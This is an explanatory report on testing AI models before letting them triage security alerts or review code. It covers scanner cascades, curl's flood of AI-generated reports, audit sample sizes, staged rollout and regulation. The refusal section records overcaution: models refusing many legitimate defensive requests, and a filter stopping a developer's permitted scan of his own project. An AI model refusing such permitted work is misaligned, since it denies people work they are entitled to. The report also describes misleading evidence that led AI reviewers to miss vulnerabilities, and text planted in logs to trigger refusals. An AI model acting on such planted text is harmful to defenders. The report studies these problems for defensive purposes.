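The harm from false assurances depends on how common they are. If 5% of an analyser's assurances were false, and each false one cut recall by 19 points, the average loss would be about one point. The danger is greater when an attacker can write the evidence. Liu and Gao cite an experiment in which misleading descriptions of code changes caused automated reviewers to miss 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities. Their own test used invented notes and single functions, so it can't show how often production tools mislead models. True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, and the real effect could be zero.

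### Checking scanner alerts one at a time

A web scanner sends attacks to a running website and looks for signs of success in the responses. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, tested whether models could remove a scanner's false findings. They prepared 200 cases on two practice websites. Of these, 87 had a real flaw and 113 were harmless. The scanner, Burp Suite Professional, flagged 91 cases, of which 70 had a real flaw and 21 were harmless.

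Burp groups related findings into alerts, about 30 in this test. All 21 false findings were in about five alerts that also contained real ones. If the model gives one verdict for a whole alert, it can't remove the false findings without also removing the real ones. The researchers therefore sent each request again and had the model judge each response separately.

| Method | Real flaws reported (of 87) | False findings (of 113) |
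|---|---|---|
| Burp alone | 70 | 21 |
| Burp, then one verdict per alert (best trade-off) | 45 | 12 |
| Burp, then one verdict per case | 48 | 11 |
| Same, with a more detailed prompt | 54 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 84 | 56 |

Judging each case worked better than judging whole alerts, but even the best version removed 16 real flaws along with 10 false findings. Precision rose only from 77% to 83%, while recall fell from 80% to 62%. The detailed prompt's advantage over the simpler one could be due to chance.

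At $20 per review, removing those 26 findings saves $520, or $32.50 for each real flaw lost. The filter at Tencent saved about $490 per real flaw lost. Part of the difference arises because most findings on the practice websites were real. If only 10% of Burp's findings were real and the error rates stayed the same, the saving would be about $395 per real flaw lost.

All ten false findings that the model removed were about SQL injection, but it also removed 13 of the 18 real SQL injection flaws. A database error can follow either a successful attack or a harmless search that contains a piece of SQL, and the responses look very similar. For the other types of flaw, the model removed three real findings and no false ones.

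Results were better with another scanner, ZAP, but the model still removed seven of 55 real findings along with eight of 27 false ones. The seven real findings involved attacks that made the server run a command without showing its output in the response. The model treated the lack of visible evidence as a sign that nothing had happened, much as GPT-4.1 did after empty log searches.

### curl's flood of reports

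Anyone can report a flaw in curl, an open-source data-transfer program with billions of installations, and every report has to be checked. In September 2025, seven experienced maintainers were handling three or four security reports a week. Each report took anywhere from hours to several days to assess, and only a small fraction described a real vulnerability, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025).

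Some reports were entirely invented. One example in Stenberg's October slides names a function that doesn't exist, describes a crash that doesn't happen and includes made-up output from a debugging tool. According to It's FOSS (2026), seven reports arrived within 16 hours in January 2026. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability.

curl's bounty for confirmed vulnerabilities began in April 2019 and paid just over $100,000 for 87 of them, according to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to try to reduce "terror reporting", according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). It also stopped taking reports through the HackerOne platform, but SRLabs notes that it announced a return in February because the alternative on GitHub didn't meet its needs.

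Reports then became better and more frequent. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, calls them "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from the non-profit that runs the certificate service Let's Encrypt, describes the same change across open-source software. It adds that reports are still often wrong about severity or exploitability.

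| Period | Reports to curl | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to September 2025 | Almost 600 | At most about 15% confirmed |
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week | A small fraction valid |
| First weeks of 2026 | 20, including seven in 16 hours | No vulnerabilities among the seven |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | 13 confirmed vulnerabilities pending on 24 October |
| 5 November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email | 44 rated low and one medium by the sender |

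The October figures come from *Daniel's week* of 24 October (Stenberg, 2026). Ten a day is about 20 times the rate a year earlier. *Daniel's week* of 9 October (Stenberg, 2026) reported 24 vulnerabilities awaiting the next release, a record for curl.

Better reports take longer to check. A maintainer needs only minutes to reject a report about a function that doesn't exist, but has to understand a correct report before deciding whether the bug affects security. In his slides, Stenberg describes AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. He also mentions duplicate reports, which arise because several people run the same tools.

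Findings that come with proofs of concept still have to be checked. The 45 findings in November came from an Anthropic scanning service that curl had signed up for. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they arrived with code to reproduce them and, in many cases, a suggested fix. If deciding whether each one was a vulnerability took three hours, checking all 45 would take one person more than three working weeks.

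curl has responded by making part of the checking public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that since 26 October, people have had to file vulnerabilities of low or medium severity as public issues. Over the last few years, more than 90% of submissions fell below high severity. Outsiders can comment on each assessment and object if the team dismisses a report as "just a bug", according to *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026). That may correct some wrong dismissals, but only of flaws that somebody has reported.

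### Who does the checking

At curl, bad reports take up the time of the people who receive them. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) points out that people without expertise can now easily produce convincing but invalid reports. One answer is for the finder to check each report before submitting it.

GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried checking each finding in a pilot called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a repair. By 15 November, maintainers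 had fixed 55 of the flaws and released 14 of the fixes.

The researchers spent about two days on manual checks for each project. With an average of 16 or 17 reports per project, that is about one hour per report if one person did the checks, or seven if the whole team worked both days. An ImageMagick maintainer said just reading and understanding a report used to take 30 to 60 minutes, so the checks may have taken Microsoft more time than they saved maintainers on reading. But the checks also kept thousands of raw findings away from people who often work unpaid.

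The pilot doesn't show how many of the discarded findings were real flaws. Microsoft also had a product to promote, a new version of its security model that it announced at the same time.

GitHub Security Lab handles its findings similarly. According to Stöckli, a researcher validates every report, includes a proof of concept, and usually sends it from a personal account so that maintainers have someone to ask. The lab's 95% fix rate is encouraging, but it covers only the reports the lab chose to send.

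In an October 2026 guide to this work, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, recommends finding possible flaws in one step and confirming them in another, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities. Liu and Gao's results partly support this, since a separate call made one model better at spotting false evidence.

The guide also advises developers to:

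- repeat scans, using several approaches, until they stop finding anything useful
- remove duplicates before validating and ranking the findings
- run the AI in an isolated environment, with human approval for risky actions
- require automated tests and human review for every AI-written repair
- turn each fixed flaw into a test or a static-analysis rule, so that it can't quietly return

In the guide, Wheeler notes the disputed 1Password study's argument that judging a complex repair often takes at least as much understanding as producing a correct one.

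### Flaws and attacks that nobody reports

In Sun and colleagues' test, Burp missed 17 of the 87 real flaws, so the model that checked its findings never received them. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro examined all 200 cases directly, it found 84 of the flaws, including most of the 17 that Burp missed.

The company with 10,000 alerts a day has the same problem. Its analysts could check every alert the model passes on without making a mistake and still miss the roughly 180 attacks a year whose alerts the model closes.

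Checking findings may not reveal that the model has become worse. Suppose the provider changes the model and recall falls from 95% to 70%. On average, analysts would confirm seven of the day's ten attacks instead of 9.5, and the drop would look the same as a fall in the number of attacks.

### How many closed alerts would somebody have to audit?

Auditing a random sample of the alerts that the model closes can measure how many attacks it misses, but the sample must be very large because missed attacks are so rare. At 95% recall, only about one closed alert in 19,000 is an attack, so an auditor would have to review about 57,000 closed alerts for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack.

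The table shows how many random audits would demonstrate a given recall with 95% confidence if they found no missed attacks, assuming ten attacks a day and a 5% false-positive rate. The last column gives the number of known attacks a test would need if the model missed none of them.

| Recall to demonstrate | Random audits | Cost at $20 each | Known attacks in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57,000 | $1.1 million | 59 |
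| 98% | 142,000 | $2.8 million | 149 |
| 99% | 284,000 | $5.7 million | 299 |
| 99.7% | 948,000 | $19 million | 998 |

For 99% recall, the company would need 284,000 audits, enough to cover every alert the model closes in a month, so it might as well not use the model. At 100 audits a day, the work would take almost eight years, and the model would be obsolete long before it was finished. These figures assume that auditors recognise every attack. If they recognise only 83%, as the SOC staff did in the earlier experiment, the company would need about 20% more audits.

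The same difficulty affects code. Suppose a model misses five flaws in a project with 10,000 functions, each in a different function. A reviewer would have to read about 4,500 randomly chosen functions for a 95% chance of reading at least one that contains a missed flaw, and would then have to recognise the flaw.

Audits can find missed attacks with fewer reviews when they focus on suspicious cases, such as alerts the model closed after its searches found nothing. If 5% of closed alerts contained 60% of the missed attacks, auditing only that 5% would take about 4,700 reviews, rather than 57,000, for the same chance of finding one. A company should probably do this, because each discovery can prevent harm and expose a pattern of mistakes. But these audits give no information about the other 95% of closed alerts, which include the attacks that the model confidently mistook for harmless activity.

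A company could also put staged attacks into the live queue and count how many the model closes. This solves the shortage of attacks, since 299 staged attacks can replace 284,000 random audits. But it is itself a way of testing the model, so it isn't an alternative to testing.

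## What should be shown before a model is relied on?

Before a company lets a model close alerts or approve code by itself, it should have evidence that the model misses few enough attacks or flaws on the company's own systems. It needs much less evidence for a model that only suggests leads, because people still do their own searching.

The argument for testing first has five premises:

1. Nobody usually looks again at an alert the model has closed, so a missed attack can do damage before anyone notices the mistake.
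2. Checking the alerts that the model passes on doesn't reveal the attacks it missed.
3. Public test scores don't predict how many attacks a model will miss at a particular company. GPT-5 judged 98% of the alerts in SIABench correctly but failed the Cyber Defense Benchmark completely.
4. A test on known attacks can measure the misses.
5. The test prevents losses greater than its own cost plus the cost of waiting for it.

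The earlier evidence supports the first four. The fifth depends on the company, and it is the premise most open to objection.

### Attackers won't wait

Attackers already use AI, so a company that spends weeks testing a model may have weaker defences in the meantime. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives two examples of attackers using AI. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign that reportedly broke into devices using stolen passwords. In June, investigators found that attackers had used AI agents to test malicious code against different security products.

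Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and US export controls took it offline within a week. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that about 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the ban. They were objecting to the loss of a tool, but a company can still use a model for advice while testing it.

A rough calculation can show whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the company with 10,000 alerts a day has 21 analysts, who can read about 500 of them. They read only the 500 that its severity rules pick out, which include eight of the day's ten attacks. If a model with 95% recall picked the 500 instead, they would include an average of 9.5 attacks. At $10,000 per missed attack, the model would save $15,000 a day, so waiting six weeks would cost $630,000. But if the model's recall were actually 70%, the company would lose $10,000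 a day more than it does with the severity rules, or $3.65 million in a year if nobody noticed.

If q is the probability that the model is the bad one, the test is worthwhile when

q × $3,650,000 > (1 − q) × cost of waiting + cost of the test

The six-week trial described below costs about $100,000, so it is worthwhile if q is above 17%. A two-week test without live alerts costs about $41,000 and is worthwhile if q is above 6.5%. In ALERT-BENCH, all five common designs missed at least 40% of attacks. Newer models may do much better, but a company that doesn't know how often its own model misses attacks would find it hard to justify a q below 6.5%.

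For a company with 100 alerts a day and one attack every ten days, the bad model would cost $36,500 a year, which is less than the two-week test would cost. Such a company should probably leave the decision to a person, or buy a service whose seller can show test results from similar customers.

### Models change faster than tests

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, with another version in between. Even government testers have trouble keeping up. AISI received a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview after it had already published its tests of the model. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes how the industry was redesigning its measures of cyber ability in the summer of 2026.

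Unlike a test of maximum ability, a company's acceptance test keeps its value when every model gets nearly everything right, because the company wants a model that catches every attack.

Repeating the test is also quick once the cases exist. The alert-triage suite described earlier needs 13,000 verdicts. Tsegai and colleagues measured 12.7 seconds per alert for AIDA, so the suite would take about 46 hours if it ran one alert at a time, or just over two hours if it ran 20 in parallel.

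A trial on live alerts can't go faster than the alerts arrive. The old version of the model can keep handling alerts while the new one goes through the trial. If the provider withdraws the old version before the trial ends, the company should return the alerts to its analysts and severity rules until the trial is over.

### People and older tools make mistakes too

Companies rarely measure how many attacks their own analysts miss. The few available figures are not flattering.

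In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested Microsoft's AI agent for judging emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts who had the agent's help found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. If that means their share of correct verdicts was 1.77 times as high, the control group was right at most 56% of the time. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

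| People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced SOC analysts, according to *SIR-Bench* | Security incidents | Caught about 85–90% of attacks and dismissed 70–80% of harmless cases |
| 12 SOC employees, in Moosmann and colleagues' study | Alarms from their own workplace | 83% right |
| Campus volunteers, in Layman and Roden's experiment | Simulated login alerts | 74–76% right |
| Analysts without AI help, in Bono's trial | Reported emails | Probably no more than 56% right |

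The tasks are too different to compare the rows. The first row can be roughly compared with AI: the agent in *SIR-Bench* missed 14 of 475 attacks, and analysts with the error rates in that row would miss between 48 and 71. But Amazon was testing its own agent, and the analysts' figures come from SOC records rather than the same cases. Those records may leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so the analysts' real recall could be lower.

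Older tools can also fail badly. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AI agents attacked a copy of the institute's research platform, and a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. In 2024, GAO recommended that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) document how it tests an automated tool that detects personal information, and set a schedule for monitoring it. Wei and colleagues mention an earlier machine-learning system that closes harmless alerts by imitating analysts, so it has presumably learned some of their mistakes.

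A company shouldn't reject a model for missing 5% of attacks if its current process misses 20%. It should put its analysts and severity rules through the same test as the model and compare the results.

There are still two reasons to hold a model to a higher standard than a person. Different analysts make different mistakes, but a model may make the same one on every similar alert. Attackers can also buy many security products and practise against them in private, as they did in GAO's June example, but they can't practise against a particular analyst.

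### Local trials teach more than benchmarks

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre, warns that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily lead to finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. Teams from nine government organisations spent a month scanning their public code with frontier models. They made 407 findings, some of them critical, and the tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. The organisations have fixed all the critical weaknesses.

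AISI's trial took two weeks and cost less than £1,000 in tokens. It showed, as no benchmark could have, that asking a model to read the source code took the least preparation but the most staff time overall, because experienced engineers had to work out which of the many "high" and "critical" reports mattered. Some reports described deliberate design choices, and others described problems that another part of the code already prevented.

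These are good reasons to prefer a local trial, but they don't show that a company can skip testing. Neither trial had a complete list of the flaws, so the 407 findings could be most of the flaws in that code or a small fraction of them. A local trial can measure how much a model misses only if it includes known flaws or attacks. Both organisations had people check the findings, and AISI worked on a system separate from the one its researchers use.

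### Giving a model authority in stages

The company can start with a cheap test and extend the model's authority as the evidence grows:

| Stage | What the model does | When it can move on |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits | Nothing yet | The person responsible for losses has approved them |
| Offline test | Judges staged attacks and past alerts | The results are within the limits |
| Silent trial | Judges live alerts, but nobody acts on its verdicts | Four weeks of results are within the limits |
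| Limited authority | Closes one low-risk type of alert | It has caught enough new staged attacks |
| Wider authority | Closes more types, added one at a time | It goes back a stage if it breaks a limit |

The silent trial can expose problems that an offline test misses, such as logs that arrive late or searches that time out at busy hours. Analysts shouldn't see the model's verdicts during the trial, because they might start agreeing with it out of habit. Analysts in Bono's trial didn't simply accept the agent's verdict that an email was malicious, but in alert triage it would be more dangerous to habitually accept a verdict that something is harmless.

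An alert is low-risk only if a miss would do little damage, however rarely it turns out to be an attack. The shop could start with alerts about requests for pages that don't exist. Someone guessing page addresses hasn't broken in yet, and their next step may raise another alert. People should keep handling alerts about new administrator accounts for much longer.

The company should also look at the results for each type of alert, because an overall figure doesn't show how much they vary. In *SIR-Bench*, the agent's overall recall was 97.1%, but it missed six of 100 attacks that involved badly configured cloud settings and only one of 135 password-guessing attacks. It also flagged 52% of the harmless alerts about malicious files.

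Once the model is closing alerts, the company can put ten new staged attacks a week into the live queue and withdraw the model's authority if it misses two or more in one week. A model with 98% recall would trigger this rule in about 1.6% of weeks, or roughly once every 14 months. If recall fell to 70%, the rule would have an 85% chance of being triggered in any given week. Smaller declines take longer to detect. At 95% recall, the company would need about six weeks of tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one miss.

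The company also needs a fallback, so it should keep the old severity rules working and enough trained analysts to use them. When it stops relying on the model, it should reopen the alerts that the model closed since the last successful check, starting with the most dangerous types. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the sudden shutdown of Fable 5, when a company that depended on the model would have needed its fallback the same day.

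### Limits and costs for closing alerts

The company with 10,000 alerts a day could set these limits for its offline test, using 300 staged attacks, 300 harmless look-alikes and 10,000 ordinary alerts:

| Measure | Most the company will accept | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 1 of 300 | Shows at least 98% recall with 95% confidence |
| Ordinary alerts passed on | 500 of 10,000 | The 21 analysts can't read more |
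| Look-alikes whose verdict changes in five runs | 15 of 300 | If many verdicts are unstable, a small update could change them |
| Refusals and errors | 50 of 10,000, all sent to a person | These take up some of the analysts' 500 reviews |

The model judges each attack five times, and the attack counts as missed if the model closes it even once. If the model had a 10% chance of closing a particular attack in each run, five independent runs would reveal the problem 41% of the time.

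The limit on misses is strict enough to reject some good models:

| Share of attacks the model would pass on in all five runs | Chance of missing no more than one of 300 |
|---|---|
| 98% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 20% |
| 99.5% | 56% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

A larger test would reduce this problem. With 1,000 attacks, the company could allow up to 12 misses and still be 95% confident that recall was at least 98%. A model with 99.5% recall would almost always pass. The extra 700 attacks would cost $42,000 if each took an hour to stage at $60 an hour.

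With 300 attacks, the offline test and a four-week silent trial would cost about $100,000:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staging the attacks | 300 hours at $60 | $18,000 |
| Labelling the look-alikes | 300, by two analysts, at $20 each | $12,000 |
| Checking ordinary alerts that the model flags | Up to 500 at $20 | $10,000 |
| Running the offline test | 13,000 verdicts at 10.9 cents | $1,400 |
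| Running the silent trial | 280,000 alerts at 10.9 cents | $30,500 |
| Extra reviews during the trial | 50 a day for 28 days at $20 | $28,000 |

The extra reviews cover alerts that the model flags but the severity rules would leave unread. The company can mix these alerts into the analysts' ordinary work without saying where they came from. Analysts may then find some attacks they would otherwise have missed, which would reduce the harm from waiting.

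The estimate of an hour per attack assumes that software does most of the staging. *SIR-Bench* turned 129 patterns from real incidents into 794 cases by having a language model write variations, about 15% of which engineers rejected as unrealistic. The company shouldn't rely on variations alone, though, because similar cases provide less evidence than separate attacks.

If the model passes, it might first take over one type of alert, with 2,000 alerts a day, two of which are attacks. At 98% recall, it would miss about one attack every 25 days.

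### When to test again

A test result applies to the whole system that produced it, so a change to any part can make it out of date:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model misses attacks that the old one caught | The offline test and a short silent trial |
| Prompt | An instruction meant to reduce false alarms makes the model dismiss attacks | The offline test |
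| Tools | A search returns fewer records, and the model treats the gap as a sign of safety | The offline test |
| Log format | A renamed field makes searches come back empty | The affected types of alert, using new logs |
| Safety filter | The model refuses, or a weaker model answers | Cases that contain malware or attack commands |

Providers don't always announce changes. Running the same 50 cases every day would cost about $5 and might reveal that something has changed.

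Safety filters can change even when the model's name stays the same. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned in July with a new filter that blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak that led to the export controls. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 later blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. An older model answers the blocked requests, so a security team that moved to Fable 5.2 would have changed both its main model and how often the older one answered.

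Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the average for all users at launch at under 5% of sessions. Security teams should expect a higher figure, because the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, as *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says. Security professionals can apply through that program for one of three levels of access with less blocking.

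Filters can also block permitted work. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple flaws in his own project, which Anthropic's policy allows. Claude Code found one flaw, and then the filter stopped the work. The developer finished the job with the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) explains that the filters check files, web search results and material from connected services as well as the user's request. An alert that includes malware might therefore trigger a refusal even if the analyst's question is harmless. An attacker could also try to trigger a refusal by planting suspicious text in a log.

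The best measurement of refusals comes from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 refused 12.2% of them overall, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests to make systems more secure, 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, 18.9% of requests to respond to incidents and none of the requests to analyse logs. An agent that had to do one task of each of the first three kinds would get through all three without a refusal only 30% of the time, if refusals were independent.

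Telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to increase refusals. The model refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention from those same 21.8%-refusal requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. A company that adds "you are an authorised security agent" to its prompt should check whether refusals go up.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers weigh how much a request would help an attacker against how much it would help defenders. Until filters do this well, a company's software should send every refusal to a person and must never treat a refusal as a finding that nothing is wrong.

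### What do governments require?

Governments give plenty of advice about testing AI security tools, but few laws specifically require it.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a legal requirement to test these models before use. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before sale or use, against measures and thresholds set in advance. The high-risk category includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's explanatory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The requirement therefore usually wouldn't apply to an ordinary alert-triage tool.

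Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. Under national laws based on it, they have to manage cyber risks, assess whether their security measures work, and give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. These duties apply whatever tools an organisation uses, so if it lets a model close alerts, it would need some way to show that this works. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes non-binding guidance on how to comply.

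In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends showing that a system is valid and reliable under conditions like those in which it will operate, and having a way to switch it off. NIST is also preparing a profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. A preliminary draft, open for comment until 30 January 2026, covers three subjects, one of which is the use of AI for defence. The project has since been renamed the *Cyber SI Profile* (NCCoE), with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed the profile as a draft in August.

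The most directly relevant advice is in a guide to AI agents that CISA (2026) and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released on 1 May. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies recommend introducing agents gradually and using them mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and that they warn against giving agents unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to settle their aims before using AI to find vulnerabilities and to consider whether another method would serve them better.

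GAO's November report could lead to firmer rules. Its 16 options for policymakers include validating the output of AI security tools before and during deployment, and requiring a person to authorise important actions. Under another option, AI whose output can vary could not act alone in important functions until it had been certified. Certification would be difficult at present, because GAO found that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating the defensive abilities of generative AI.
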